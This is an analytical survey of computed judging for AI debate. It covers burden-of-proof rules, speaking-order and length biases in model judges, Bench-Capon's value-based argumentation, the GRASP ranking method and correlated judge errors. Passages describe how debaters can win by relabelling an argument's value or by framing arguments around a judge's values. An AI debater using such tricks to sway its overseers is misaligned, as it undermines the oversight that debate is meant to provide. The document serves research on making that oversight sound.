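In some debates, neither side is the obvious one to bear the burden of proof. When Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, both are asserting something. Each could bear the burden for their own answer, but then both might fail to meet it, and the rules would have to allow a draw or choose a winner at random.

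### The advantage of speaking last

Nobody can answer an argument made in the final turn, which gives the last speaker an advantage under DF-QuAD and a larger one under grounded semantics.

Experiments with other kinds of judges have found effects of speaking order in both directions. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* reports a significant bias towards the second debater when the debaters spoke in turn. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) found a bias towards the first. Its judges were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the 72 debates where the researchers hadn't tried to exploit a bias, the figures were 75% and 32%, so the first speaker won 68% of the time even when wrong.

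*When Order Matters* (2026) also found an advantage for the first speaker, in discussions where three models reached a majority answer. When a strong model spoke before two weaker ones rather than after them, it had more influence and the group's answers were more accurate. These models were not arguing before a judge, so the result is weaker evidence about AI debate. Together, the studies suggest that a model or human judge may favour either position, depending on the set-up. Under grounded semantics, the direction of the bias is at least known in advance.

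Competitive debate formats handle speaking order differently. In policy debate, the National Speech & Debate Association's *High School Unified Manual* (2026) gives the first and last speeches to the affirmative side, which also has to prove the resolution. In Public Forum, the winner of a coin toss chooses either a side or a speaking position, and the loser makes the other choice. The toss makes the order fair over many debates, but it doesn't make any single verdict more accurate.

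The length of each turn matters too. Jacobs recounts that early formats limited only each side's total speaking time, so affirmative teams would say little at first and save most of their case for the rebuttal. By the 1920s this had become annoying enough that organisers limited the length of each speech.

For a computed judge, a more direct remedy is to run the debate twice, reversing the speaking order the second time. If the same side wins both times, speaking last didn't decide the outcome. If the last speaker wins each time, the result is effectively a tie, and the burden of persuasion can settle it.

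### Choosing the rule in advance

One objection is that a burden rule brings back the human judgement that a computed verdict was meant to replace. Someone has to decide that Pro must prove safety and that 0.8 is safe enough, because neither choice can be derived mathematically. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the choice of premise types as a matter of policy.

The usual alternative, however, is a judge with no stated burden rule. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024) found that GPT-3.5, an early model judge, tended to favour the Pro side. It did so even after the researchers removed the effects of the order and wording of the answer options, so Con in effect bore a burden that no one had assigned. With a computed judge, people can write the rule down before the debate, apply it to every case and check afterwards whether the verdict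 follows from it.

This reply covers the choice of rule but not the priorities or strengths to which the rule applies. Gordon and colleagues note that in a criminal trial, the jury has to compare the strength of the testimony. The rule may also change. Prakken and Sartor point out that courts sometimes make exceptions to the usual allocation, for instance for fairness, and that the parties can argue about who should bear the burden. If AI debaters could also argue about this, the allocation would become another disputed claim that needs its own burden rule.

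## Verdicts that depend on an audience's values

Some debates have no single right winner even when both sides agree on all the facts. Bench-Capon (2003), in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*, gives the example of taxes. One side wants to raise them to promote equality, and the other wants to lower them to promote enterprise. Each side accepts the other's prediction and considers both equality and enterprise good, so they disagree only about which matters more.

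Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2021), in *Value-based Argumentation*, use an idea from the philosopher John Searle to distinguish factual questions from decisions about what to do. Beliefs about the past and present have to fit the one world that exists, so a factual question has a right answer. When people decide what to do, they try to make the world fit their wishes, and reasonable people can wish for different things. For example, whether a patch stops a crash is a factual question, but whether to delay a release for more tests depends partly on values.

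### Values, audiences and failed attacks

Bench-Capon's value-based argumentation framework adds to Dung's arguments and attacks a set of values, a function *val* that assigns one value to each argument, and a set of audiences. An argument's value is whatever accepting the argument would promote or defend. An audience is an ordering of the values, so a verdict for an audience does not predict how real people would vote.

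An attack succeeds only if the audience doesn't rank the target's value higher:

B defeats A if B attacks A and the audience does not prefer val(A) to val(B)

An attack between two arguments with the same value therefore always succeeds. Deleting the failed attacks leaves an ordinary argument graph for that audience, which grounded semantics can evaluate. If the audience ranks all the values, the deletions also break every cycle that contains more than one value, because at least one argument in the cycle attacks an argument with a higher-ranked value, and that attack fails.

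Bench-Capon calls an argument subjectively acceptable if at least one audience accepts it and objectively acceptable if every audience does. An objectively acceptable argument is accepted however the values are ranked, but it may still be false.

### The medical records debate

Suppose two AI systems debate whether a hospital should release medical records for research.

| Argument | Side | Content | Value | Relation |
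|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pro | The hospital should release the records for research | Health | Root claim |
| B | Con | Releasing them breaks patients' consent | Privacy | Attacks A |
| C | Pro | The patients agreed to research use | Fact | Attacks B |

Before Pro raises C, the winner depends on the audience. If the audience puts health first, B's attack on A fails and grounded semantics accepts both A and B. This audience agrees that the release breaks consent but considers the research more important. If the audience puts privacy first, B defeats A and Con wins.

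C changes this because Bench-Capon treats fact as a value that every audience ranks first. Rejecting a fact because one prefers another value would be wishful thinking. C therefore defeats B for both audiences, and both accept A.

Con could dispute the fact by arguing that the consent forms never mentioned research (D). C and D then attack each other, and grounded semantics accepts neither.

| Arguments in the debate | Health first | Privacy first |
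|---|---|---|
| A and B | A accepted | A rejected |
| A, B and C | A accepted | A accepted |
| A, B, C and D | A accepted | A undecided |

In the last row, the audience that puts privacy first needs a burden of proof to reach a verdict, while the audience that puts health first can reach one without knowing what the forms contained.

Audiences can also agree without the help of a fact. In Bench-Capon's main example, a diabetic called Hal loses his insulin in an accident and takes some from Carla's house while she is out. The arguments form a chain, each attacking the one before:

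- Hal may take the insulin to save his life (life).
- Taking it infringes Carla's property rights (property).
- It doesn't if Hal compensates her (property).
- Nobody should die for being too poor to pay, so Hal need not compensate her (life).

Without values, grounded semantics accepts the argument about poverty and the property objection, and so rejects Hal's right to take the insulin. With values, both audiences accept that right. If an audience ranks life above property, the property objection is too weak to defeat the right. If it ranks property above life, the argument about poverty fails to defeat the one about compensation, which then defeats the property objection. The audiences disagree only about whether Hal owes Carla compensation.

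### Fixing one ordering

A judge of AI debates could use a single ordering of values for every verdict. Each debate would then have one winner, or a tie that a burden rule can break, as training requires, and people could inspect the ordering beforehand. Otherwise, the judge may apply an ordering that nobody has stated. Giovannelli and Kent (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, point out that language models acquire implicit values in training, and that giving ethics a weight of zero in a model judge's scoring doesn't remove those values.

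However, somebody has to choose how the values are ranked, and that choice can determine the answer. Atkinson and Bench-Capon analyse a debate about reducing road deaths, using the same assumptions about drivers throughout. Ranking the government's budget first, life second and freedom third leads to installing speed cameras. Swapping life and freedom leads to the government doing nothing. If life outranks both budget and freedom, cameras and driver education are both defensible, and Atkinson and Bench-Capon lean towards education because it doesn't intrude on privacy.

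Atkinson and Bench-Capon note that when one party is trying to persuade another, the person being persuaded chooses how to order the values. Someone planning a holiday, for example, can decide how much warm weather matters. When a group has to decide together, no member can dictate the ordering, and one purpose of the discussion is to find one everyone can accept. The medical records debate calls for a group decision, because patients, researchers and the hospital all have a stake in it.

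*Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2019) models such a group as several agents, each with its own ordering and therefore its own graph of successful attacks. Voting on the values one pair at a time doesn't always produce a common ordering. Suppose three people rank health, privacy and fairness as follows:

- health, privacy, fairness
- privacy, fairness, health
- fairness, health, privacy

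Two of the three prefer health to privacy, two prefer privacy to fairness, and two prefer fairness to health, so the majority's preferences form a cycle.

### Reporting every ordering, or requiring agreement

The judge could instead compute a verdict for each ordering. This shows which part of the disagreement is about values, and it lets readers look up the verdict for their own priorities. But the number of orderings grows quickly with the number of values. The three values in an example from *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation* (2011) have six orderings, each with its own graph, and ten values have 3,628,800.

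Bench-Capon expects this to matter little in practice, since two values are enough for many disputes. But in general, deciding whether some audience accepts an argument is NP-complete, and deciding whether every audience does is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. A report can be much shorter than the full list if only a few comparisons matter. For the medical records debate without C, it could just say that Pro wins if health outranks privacy.

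A verdict that depends on the audience's values is probably the most honest one for decisions that affect people with different priorities. It is less useful in training, where the debaters need a result. If each side were rewarded for the share of value orderings under which it wins, an ordering that nobody holds would count as much as one that most people share.

A stricter judge would accept only what every audience accepts. Nobody would then have to rank the values, and a losing debater couldn't blame the judge's ranking. But for many claims, neither the claim nor its opposite passes this test. The rule isn't neutral in these cases, because it favours whichever side doesn't bear the burden of proof. Without C, for example, audiences disagree about releasing the records. If Pro loses whenever they disagree, the hospital keeps the records private, just as it would if privacy came first.

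Con can also create disagreement by introducing a new value. Suppose Con objects that releasing records goes against the hospital's customs, and labels this objection "tradition". Some audience ranks tradition first, and for that audience the objection defeats A unless Pro answers it with a fact or another argument from tradition. Without such an answer, Pro would lose universal acceptance even though C has answered the point about consent. Limiting the values or orderings that count in a debate could prevent this. Atkinson and Bench-Capon treat the choice of values as part of formulating the problem, and report that a general-purpose list often suits a particular problem badly.

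### Relabelling an argument to win

A debater can also gain by changing the value attached to an existing argument. In the debate without C, Con loses before an audience that puts health first when B is labeled "privacy". If Con relabels B "health", on the grounds that patients who distrust the hospital will avoid treatment, B's attack on A succeeds for every audience because both arguments now have the same value.

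This trick helps attackers more than defenders. An attacker only has to match the target's value, whereas a defender needs a value that the audience ranks strictly higher than the attacker's. Relabelling A as "privacy" would therefore gain Pro nothing before an audience that puts privacy first.

The most powerful label is "fact". B combines a factual claim that the patients didn't consent with a judgement that this is a good enough reason to keep the records private. If Con gets all of B labelled as fact, B defeats A for every audience, whatever its values. A judge should therefore split B into a factual premise and a value-based objection before assigning labels.

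Atkinson and Bench-Capon describe a pattern for arguments about actions that makes relabelling harder. The speaker has to state the circumstances, the action, its consequences, the goal these achieve and the value the goal promotes. The opponent can challenge any step, using 17 critical questions. To label B "health", Con would have to claim openly that the release would keep patients away from doctors, and Pro could ask for evidence. If the evidence is good, Con has a real argument about health, and it should count.

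People may already use a milder form of this tactic. Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values*, studied ChangeMyView, a forum where people post opinions and mark the replies that change their minds. GPT-4o-mini rated each comment on 19 values. In discussions of 135 posts, a wider gap between the values two people expressed over the whole conversation went with lower odds of persuasion, by about 32% for each standard deviation. The gap in their opening messages did not predict persuasion.

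Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh interpret this as commenters bringing their arguments closer to the poster's values, though not necessarily on purpose. The study was observational, and the final measure included the posters' own later comments, so some of the agreement may have resulted from persuasion. They warn that framing arguments around someone's values can bypass critical reflection.

AI debaters can deliberately tie their arguments to an audience's values. One prompt in the experiments in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) instructs a model to work out another agent's core values and present its own view as consistent with them. A human listener might notice that the connection is forced, but a value-based framework takes the value assigned to each argument as given, so these assignments have to be checked before the verdict is calculated.

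### Tests with language models

Few experiments from 2025 and 2026 have tested how well language models assign values to arguments or judge debates for different audiences. The two most relevant did not use Bench-Capon's framework to compute verdicts.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Rich, Differently Organized*, compared how models and human annotators labelled the values in arguments from debates. Each argument could have several labels from a list of ten broad values, such as security, tradition and benevolence. GPT-4o reached an F1 of 0.64 when simply asked for the labels. A more elaborate system, which also retrieved examples labelled by people and averaged repeated ratings, reached 0.82. It found 91% of the annotators' labels, but 26% of the labels it assigned were wrong. That may be accurate enough to describe trends across many debates, which was the study's purpose, but the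 error rate is high for a judge because one wrong label can reverse a verdict.

Giovannelli and Kent tested a model judge with different standards. Two copies of OpenAI's o4-mini, one arguing as an empiricist and the other as a believer in the supernatural, debated whether free will exists. Another copy scored each challenge and reply for logic, for duty-based ethics, or for both equally. If the scores were too close, it left the exchange unresolved. The researchers ran ten five-round debates under each standard, all starting from the same beliefs.

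| Judge's standard | Debates won by the empiricist | Debates won by the supernaturalist | Exchanges left unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic only | 8 | 2 | 7.8% |
| Logic and ethics | 10 | 0 | 11.8% |
| Ethics only | 2 | 9 | 73.2% |

The last row adds up to 11 wins, presumably because of a tie. The winner changed with the standard, but the supernaturalist's victory was less decisive than you would expect from nine wins. The debaters mostly argued about logic, so a judge interested only in ethics had little to decide. On a scale from −1 to 1, the supernaturalist's average score was 0.18 and the empiricist's was 0.07, and both positions ended with the same average strength.

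The experiment covered only one topic, free will, and one model. Free will is an odd test case because the debate isn't about what anyone should do. A test of Bench-Capon's framework would use debates about decisions, keep the arguments and attacks fixed, and change only the audience's ordering of values.

### Values that conflict by degree or within one argument

An ordering of values ignores how much of each value is at stake. Under such an ordering, an audience that puts health above privacy would release a million people's psychiatric records for a small improvement in hay fever tablets. Few people who say health matters more than privacy would accept that.

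One remedy is to split each value into levels, so that an audience can rank a major gain in health above a major loss of privacy, and that loss above a minor gain in health. Two values with two levels each have six possible orderings, provided that a major effect always outranks a minor one on the same value. Someone still has to decide which effects are major, and debaters can dispute that label too.

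Weights allow finer distinctions. Suppose A has a base strength of 0.5 and a supporter of strength 0.6, that the research would improve cancer treatment, while B has a strength of 0.8. An audience gives health a weight h and privacy a weight p, and these multiply the strengths. Under DF-QuAD:

g = (1 − 0.8p) − (1 − 0.6h) = 0.6h − 0.8p

With h at 1, Pro wins if p is below 0.75. The verdict now depends on how much the audience cares about each value and on how strong each argument is. But people who can say that health matters more to them than privacy may not know whether privacy should have a weight of 0.7 or 0.8, and here that difference decides the winner.

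The framework also assigns exactly one value to each argument, although many arguments involve several. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) includes a short argument for confronting a friend who eats your food without asking. GPT-4o found four values in it: respect for personal space, personal autonomy, respect for boundaries and respect for property. It is hard to say whether these are four values or one value described in four ways, and the answer affects how many value orderings are possible.

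This may be a bigger problem with AI debaters than with people. Li and colleagues compared human debates on 60 topics with debates on the same topics by five AI systems. They used entropy to measure how evenly each turn spread its appeals across the ten values, with higher entropy meaning a more even spread. Entropy averaged 1.25 for the human debaters and between 1.47 and 1.55 for the AI systems. But a turn can contain several arguments, so some of this spread would disappear once a program separated them.

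If an argument promotes one value at the expense of another, the framework can represent the harm as a separate objection. B, the privacy objection to releasing the records, is an example. Arguments that promote several values at once are harder to represent. *Preference-based argumentation* (Kaci and van der Torre, 2008) extends the framework to allow them. "Health matters more than privacy" is interpreted as a preference for arguments that promote health over those that promote privacy, and default assumptions are used to work out which individual arguments outrank which. The result depends on both the defaults and the audience's values, so a judge using this method would have to publish both.

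## Consistency of computed verdicts compared with model judges

If a judge publishes its ordering of values, anyone can recompute a verdict from the same argument graph and get the same answer. That is only one kind of consistency, and there are at least two others to ask about:

- Does the same graph always give the same verdict?
- Does the same transcript always give the same graph?
- Do different judges agree about the same debate?

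An argumentation semantics guarantees only the first. The other two depend on the language model that builds the graph.

Model judges are not guaranteed to be consistent, but they can be fairly stable. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), one model labelled 299 conversations twice, with differently worded instructions, and gave the same label 92% of the time. Its agreement with other models ranged from 77% to 90%, so changing the model generally affected the labels more than changing the wording did.

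### The GRASP update rule

Misra and colleagues designed GRASP (Gradual Ranking with Attacks and Support Propagation) to make different models agree more often. A model reads each ordered pair of arguments and scores how strongly the first attacks the second, from 0 to 1. GRASP then uses these scores to compute each argument's strength and ranks the arguments by strength.

Write W(i, j) for the score of i's attack on j. An argument k defends j if it attacks one of j's attackers, and the size of this defence is the product of the two attack scores, added up over all the attackers that k attacks:

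D(k, j) = sum over i of W(k, i) × W(i, j)

Every argument starts with a strength s of 1. GRASP then repeatedly updates all the strengths:

new s(j) = (1 + β × sum over k of D(k, j) × s(k)) / (1 + α × sum over i of W(i, j) × s(i))

Attacks increase the denominator and defences increase the numerator, and α and β set how much each counts. In the main experiments, α was 1 and β was 0.6, and each round moved a strength nine-tenths of the way to its new value. Despite the method's name, these experiments used no direct support relations, so the only way to help an argument was to attack its attackers.

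An example from the paper has four arguments, called here the claim, objection, rebuttal and quibble. The objection attacks the claim with a score of 1, the rebuttal attacks the objection with a score of 1, and the quibble attacks the rebuttal with a score of 0.3. Here β is 0.5, and each round moves the strengths all the way to their new values.

| Argument | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
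|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | 1 | 0.750 | 0.879 | 0.839 |
| Objection | 1 | 0.575 | 0.650 | 0.650 |
| Rebuttal | 1 | 0.769 | 0.769 | 0.769 |
| Quibble | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The claim's score falls at first because the objection starts at full strength. The score recovers as the rebuttal weakens the objection, and settles at (1 + 0.5 × 0.769) / (1 + 0.650) = 0.839. The quibble ranks first because nobody attacked it.

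Misra and colleagues prove that the strengths always settle on a single set of values if α and β are small enough. For α, the limit is 0.25 divided by the largest total attack on any argument. In one of their debates, an argument had ten attackers with an average score of 0.685, which would require an α below 0.04. The proof therefore doesn't cover the setting of 1 they used, although the strengths did settle in all their tests on artificial graphs. Even without the proof, the same graph gives the same result each time, because the calculation always starts from the same values and follows the same steps.

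### Structural sufficiency

GRASP is meant to measure a graded form of what Misra and colleagues call structural sufficiency. An argument is structurally sufficient if every argument that attacks it is itself attacked by an argument in the graph. Only attacks in the graph count.

This is a weaker condition than acceptance under grounded semantics, because the counterattacking argument doesn't have to be accepted itself. In the four-argument example, the claim and the objection that attacks it are both sufficient, because the rebuttal attacks the objection and the quibble attacks the rebuttal. Grounded semantics accepts the quibble and the objection and rejects the claim.

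In a graph where every argument has at least one attacker, every argument is structurally sufficient, so the yes-or-no version is of little use for dense graphs. The strengths GRASP assigns still distinguish between the arguments. Misra and colleagues also tested GRASP on small artificial graphs, where the definition implies that certain arguments should outrank others. GRASP broke 0.3% of these conditions. Without the defence term it broke 7.1%, and an older rule that only adds up the attacks on each argument broke 22.8%.

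### How far six models agreed

The main experiment used 300 machine-written debates with 7,000 arguments on 50 motions, such as abolishing the minimum wage. For each of 50 debates, five language models wrote a pool of 40 arguments independently of one another. The other 250 were multi-turn debates of 20 arguments each, in which one model argued both sides.

Six other models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.2 Chat and Gemini 3 Flash, acted as judges. Each ranked the arguments directly from the text, then ranked them again after reading a definition of structural sufficiency. Each also scored the attacks, and GRASP computed a third ranking from those scores.

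The researchers compared the judges' rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of arguments in the same order, 0 if they agree on half the pairs, and −1 if one reverses the other. They also counted how many of the top three arguments two judges had in common.

| Method | Tau, pooled | Tau, multi-turn | Shared top three, pooled | Shared top three, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
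| Direct ranking | 0.337 | 0.309 | 38.5% | 41.0% |
| Direct ranking with the definition | 0.393 | 0.064 | 20.8% | 25.1% |
| GRASP | 0.623 | 0.626 | 50.9% | 48.7% |

In the pooled debates, two judges ordered about 67% of argument pairs the same way when ranking directly and about 81% with GRASP. Agreement improved less at the top of the ranking, where two judges still shared only about half of their top three arguments.

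Judges who had read the definition of the criterion were still less consistent than verdicts computed from it. In the multi-turn debates, they agreed on only 53% of pairs, barely more than chance. Two other attempts to improve the direct-ranking prompt also reduced agreement. However, the pooled results for judges who had read the definition may contain an error. The paper reports that the judge furthest from the consensus differed from it on an average of 3,597 pairs, but 40 arguments form only 780 pairs.

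In a debate about requiring warrants for police searches, GRASP ranked one argument first using scores from five of the models and second using scores from the sixth. When the models ranked the arguments directly, they placed it anywhere from 5th to 20th.

### Why the rankings agree

Agreement can be high even when a ranking doesn't measure argument quality; sorting the arguments by length, for example, would give a tau of 1. GRASP's rankings were almost the reverse of a ranking by total incoming attack, with a rank correlation of about −0.96, whereas the correlation for direct rankings was close to zero. The two methods were therefore measuring different things, and the models may agree more readily about which arguments are attacked than about which are good.

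An argument can also escape attack because it is irrelevant. In a pool of 40 arguments about giving young people's votes more weight, GRASP ranked one about secure blockchain voting between first and third, depending on the model. The models' direct rankings placed it between 17th and 39th. The security of blockchain voting has little to do with whether young people's votes should count for more, so most of the other arguments were unlikely to contradict it.

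Averaging probably also contributes to the agreement. Each strength in a multi-turn debate depends directly on 19 incoming attack scores, so random errors partly cancel out, whereas a direct ranking comes from a single answer. A fairer comparison would have given the direct method a similar number of judgements, for example by asking which argument in each pair is stronger. Misra and colleagues did not test this.

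The attack scores were similar across models, with most correlations between 0.55 and 0.95, but the graphs were less alike. In a debate about breaking up technology monopolies, some models gave a score above zero to 95–98% of ordered pairs, and others to 50–65%. Keeping only attacks scored above 0.6 still left visibly different graphs. These differences matter more for grounded semantics than for a ranking, because grounded semantics treats each attack as either present or absent, and it accepts no arguments if every argument has an attacker.

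Models can also agree because they make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.206 between the errors of ten model judges. Their votes were worth only about 3.5 independent judges, even when all ten agreed:

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) ≈ 3.5

With the same correlation, six judges would be worth about three. Using models from different families did not remove the problem.

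*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) tested 32 models on natural language inference, in which a system decides how one statement bears on another. This task inspired GRASP's attack scoring. All 32 models disagreed with the human label on 38 items in one collection, 8 in another and 4 in a third. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item on average. Some items may have been hard, so this doesn't prove that the models share a bias.

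Shared errors also affect how models judge one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they marked wrong answers as right when they would have given the same answers. In *DS@GT ARC at Touché*, judges agreed strongly about debate replies partly because they belonged to the same model family, and estimates of accuracy based on that agreement did not reliably match the official scores. Checking a model's answers for contradictions can expose some shared errors, but *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) notes that this check cannot detect errors that are internally consistent.

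Letting judges talk to one another can produce agreement without improving accuracy. Carro and colleagues put three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on a panel and gave them conflicting background beliefs, some true and some false. When the panel had to reach a consensus, judges in the minority changed their answer 53.8% of the time, compared with 5.1% for those in the majority. Accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%.

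Misra and colleagues have evidence that the attack scores reflect more than shared bias. They took 152 points from a debate website where human editors had paired each point with a counterpoint. Models gave the counterpoint's attack on its point an average score of 0.756, compared with 0.382 for other arguments' attacks on the same point. The counterpoint was among the five strongest attackers for 67.4% of the points, but the strongest for only 23.1%. Some of the other arguments may also have been good objections, so a lower rank isn't always a mistake.

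### From a ranking to a winner

GRASP ranks arguments but doesn't determine which side won, and different rules for choosing a winner can give different results. In the four-argument example, the claim and the rebuttal belong to Pro, and the objection and the quibble belong to Con. Pro wins if the rule compares the claim with the objection, by 0.839 to 0.650. Con wins if the rule adds up each side's strengths, by 1.650 to 1.608, or if it picks the side with the top-ranked argument. Even if six models agreed on the whole ranking, the winner would still depend on the rule.

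Misra and colleagues added up the strengths GRASP gave each side's arguments in 5,717 online debates where people had voted for the more convincing side. The side with the higher total matched the voters' choice 49.3% of the time, and GRASP's margins had almost no correlation with the voters' margins (−0.009). The attack scores in this test came from RoBERTa, an older and smaller model, so better scores might have improved the match. The researchers take the result as evidence that withstanding attacks is different from convincing people.

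### Order, length and style

Models that judge debates directly have well-documented biases. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, used 15 legal cases that had divided real appeal courts. AI advocates wrote arguments for each side, and models acted as judges in 20 configurations. Reversing the order of the parties changed 11% to 58% of the verdicts, depending on the configuration, and 11% to 18% for the large proprietary models.

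Eight configurations significantly favored one position, three the first party and five the second. Some of the other changes were probably random, since models sometimes changed their answers even without reading any arguments. But in almost all configurations, reversing the order had a substantially larger effect than this random variation.

A judge can also be consistent because the debate has little effect on its verdict. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), model judges chose the same side of a question in about 85% of repeated debates, even when the debaters changed. This suggests that their prior beliefs strongly influenced the verdict.

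The length of an argument affects how well models assess it. When Sanayei and colleagues asked models to rank arguments with a plain prompt, the correlation with the ranking computed from the graph was 0.42 for the shortest quarter of arguments and 0.11 for the second-longest quarter. Adding solved examples with written-out reasoning raised the correlation to between 0.63 and 0.69 for all four quarters, so better prompts can greatly reduce the effect of length.

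*Judging the Judges* (2026) measured biases in how models compare pairs of answers, rather than debates. The bias towards a particular style was more than seven times as strong in the most affected judge as in the least affected. Length bias varied between model families, so a correction that works for one family may not work for another.

People have similar weaknesses. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 369 people judged debates about detective stories. When one side used padding, jargon, fallacies or misleading first impressions, verdicts moved towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points. The study included only manipulations that had changed the verdict of at least one of six model judges, so it is not a fair test of whether people or models are easier to mislead.

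### Biases that can return through the attack scores

GRASP should remove most of the effect of speaking order. The model that scores an attack receives only the two arguments, without the motion, the speakers' names or the rest of the debate. The attacking argument always comes first in the prompt, but the model scores every pair in both directions, so a general bias toward the first text would affect both sides' scores.

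Length and style are harder to remove because they are part of the text the model reads. A long argument contains more statements to contradict, which could raise the scores of attacks on it. Confident or technical wording could make an argument seem harder to refute. Even a small bias adds up. If jargon lowers each of 19 incoming attack scores by 0.05, the total falls by 0.95, almost as much as removing one attack of full strength. Averaging reduces random errors, but not errors that all go in the same direction.

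A model's prior beliefs can return to influence the verdict in the same way. Under the prompt, a pair of arguments scores 1 when one "directly contradicts or strongly refutes" the other. A model can recognise a contradiction without determining which argument is true, but it might give a low score to a good refutation whose premises it doesn't believe.

Models also differ in how harshly they score. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 models with human raters on 631 debate speeches. Strong models ranked the speeches much as people did but gave lower scores, especially to machine-written speeches. Under DF-QuAD, harsher scoring can change the verdict even when the ranking of arguments stays the same. If a root claim starts at 0.5 and has one supporter of strength 0.7 and two attackers of strength 0.4 each, it ends at 0.53 and Pro wins. If a harsher model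 halves all three strengths, the claim ends at 0.495 and Con wins.

One way to measure these effects would be to pad one side's arguments or add jargon without changing their content, then score the attacks again. Misra and colleagues could not learn much about this from their experiment, because they had asked for short arguments in a plain style.

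## Accuracy of computed verdicts: whether the right side wins

Judges can agree with one another about a debate and all be wrong. To measure how often a computed verdict is right, researchers first have to decide what it ought to match. There are three candidates:

- the truth, when the question has a known answer
- the decision of a human audience, jury or court
- survival of the recorded attacks, meaning how well the root claim withstands the objections in the graph

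Any program that applies a semantics correctly matches the third, because the semantics defines survival. The first two need experiments.

### Truth, persuasion and survival

In the patch debate, DF-QuAD gives Pro's claim a strength of 0.718, so the computed verdict is for Pro. Suppose the patch actually fails on old 32-bit machines, which neither debater mentioned. If a jury of engineers votes for Pro because Pro writes well, the computed verdict matches the jury's, but both are wrong. If the jury instead votes for Con because it dislikes Pro's tone, the jury is right by luck and the computed verdict is still wrong.

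Human decisions are an unreliable substitute for the truth. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, people who had read a debate were right 57.6% of the time. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges of factual claims were right 70.1% of the time. Suppose a jury is right in 70% of debates and a computed verdict matches the jury in 78%. The computed verdict could then be right in anywhere from 48% of debates, if the jury was right every time the two disagreed, to 92%, if the jury was wrong every time they disagreed.

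*Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a finding by Khan and colleagues about consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. Stronger advisers persuaded judges more often but made them less accurate. A program trained to predict those judges' verdicts would also learn their mistakes.

GRASP's margins have a near-zero correlation with online votes, which suggests that surviving attacks is also different from persuading people. For some debates, though, a human decision is the right target for a computed verdict. No fact settles whether a country should raise taxes to promote equality, and whether a reply changed someone's mind is a fact about that person.

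### Predicting what people decided

Han and colleagues tested computed verdicts on 2,186 yes-or-no questions from six collections of debates. They counted the human outcome of each debate as the correct answer and removed announcements of winners and votes from the transcripts.

For Qnt-Arg, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote and rated the arguments. Perplexity Decider, a decision model that returns probabilities for fixed answers rather than text, supplied the base strength of the root claim. DF-QuAD then computed the result. The table compares Qnt-Arg with the decision model alone, the best direct method. The sizes of the first five collections follow from the published percentages.

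| Collection | Question | Cases | Decision model | Qnt-Arg | Net change in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChangeMyView | Did these replies change the poster's view? | 498 | 70.28% | 70.88% | +3 |
| DebateArt | Did Pro win? | 94 | 77.66% | 76.60% | −1 |
| CEDAR | Did the affirmative side win? | 489 | 66.46% | 67.89% | +7 |
| IQ2 | Did the side in favour gain more support? | 105 | 60.00% | 60.00% | 0 |
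| Supreme Court | Did the petitioner win? | 500 | 76.60% | 81.00% | +22 |
| Wikipedia | Did the discussion end in this outcome (such as "keep")? | 500 | 97.80% | 97.80% | 0 |
| All | | 2,186 | 76.99% | 78.41% | +31 |

DeepSeek was right 74.38% of the time when it read the transcripts and answered directly. ArgLLM, the earlier system by Freedman and colleagues, was right 65.69% of the time with one layer of arguments and 64.64% with two. Turning a debate into a graph can therefore make the verdict considerably less accurate than asking a model directly.

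Qnt-Arg got 31 more answers right than the decision model, 22 of them on the Supreme Court cases and nine out of 1,686 in the other five collections together. On the Supreme Court cases, the simpler method of asking DeepSeek five times and taking the majority answer did better than Qnt-Arg, with 83.60% right. Han and colleagues report no significance test. A net gain of 31 would be significant on the usual test only if Qnt-Arg had changed fewer than about 250 of the decision model's answers.

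The arguments helped most when the decision model was unsure. In the roughly 1,270 cases where its confidence was at least 0.8, Qnt-Arg corrected 25 errors and introduced 33. In the remaining 900 or so, it gained a net 39 right answers, or about four percentage points. DF-QuAD already makes confident estimates harder to overturn, since a root claim that starts at 0.6 falls below 0.5 once g is below about −0.17, whereas one that starts at 0.9 needs a g below about −0.44. A system could go further and consult the graph only when the model is unsure, though someone would have to choose the cut-off before seeing the results.

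### How much of the gain belongs to the semantics

Qnt-Arg was about four percentage points more accurate than DeepSeek answering directly. The decision model alone accounts for 2.6 of those points, which leaves 1.4 for everything that the arguments, ratings and semantics added. Han and colleagues also changed one part of the method at a time:

| Version of Qnt-Arg | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete method, two layers of arguments | 78.41% |
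| One layer of arguments | 78.32% |
| One combined rating for each argument and its arrow | 76.72% |
| Decision model supplies all the numbers | 76.53% |
| DeepSeek supplies all the numbers | 75.30% |
| Root claim starts at a neutral 0.5 | 74.75% |
| Neutral start and combined ratings | 72.37% |

With a neutral start, the arguments alone decide the outcome. This version gave only eight more right answers than DeepSeek did from reading the transcripts, and it was less accurate than the decision model. Much of the complete method's accuracy therefore comes from a model's assessment of the whole debate, made before the semantics is applied.

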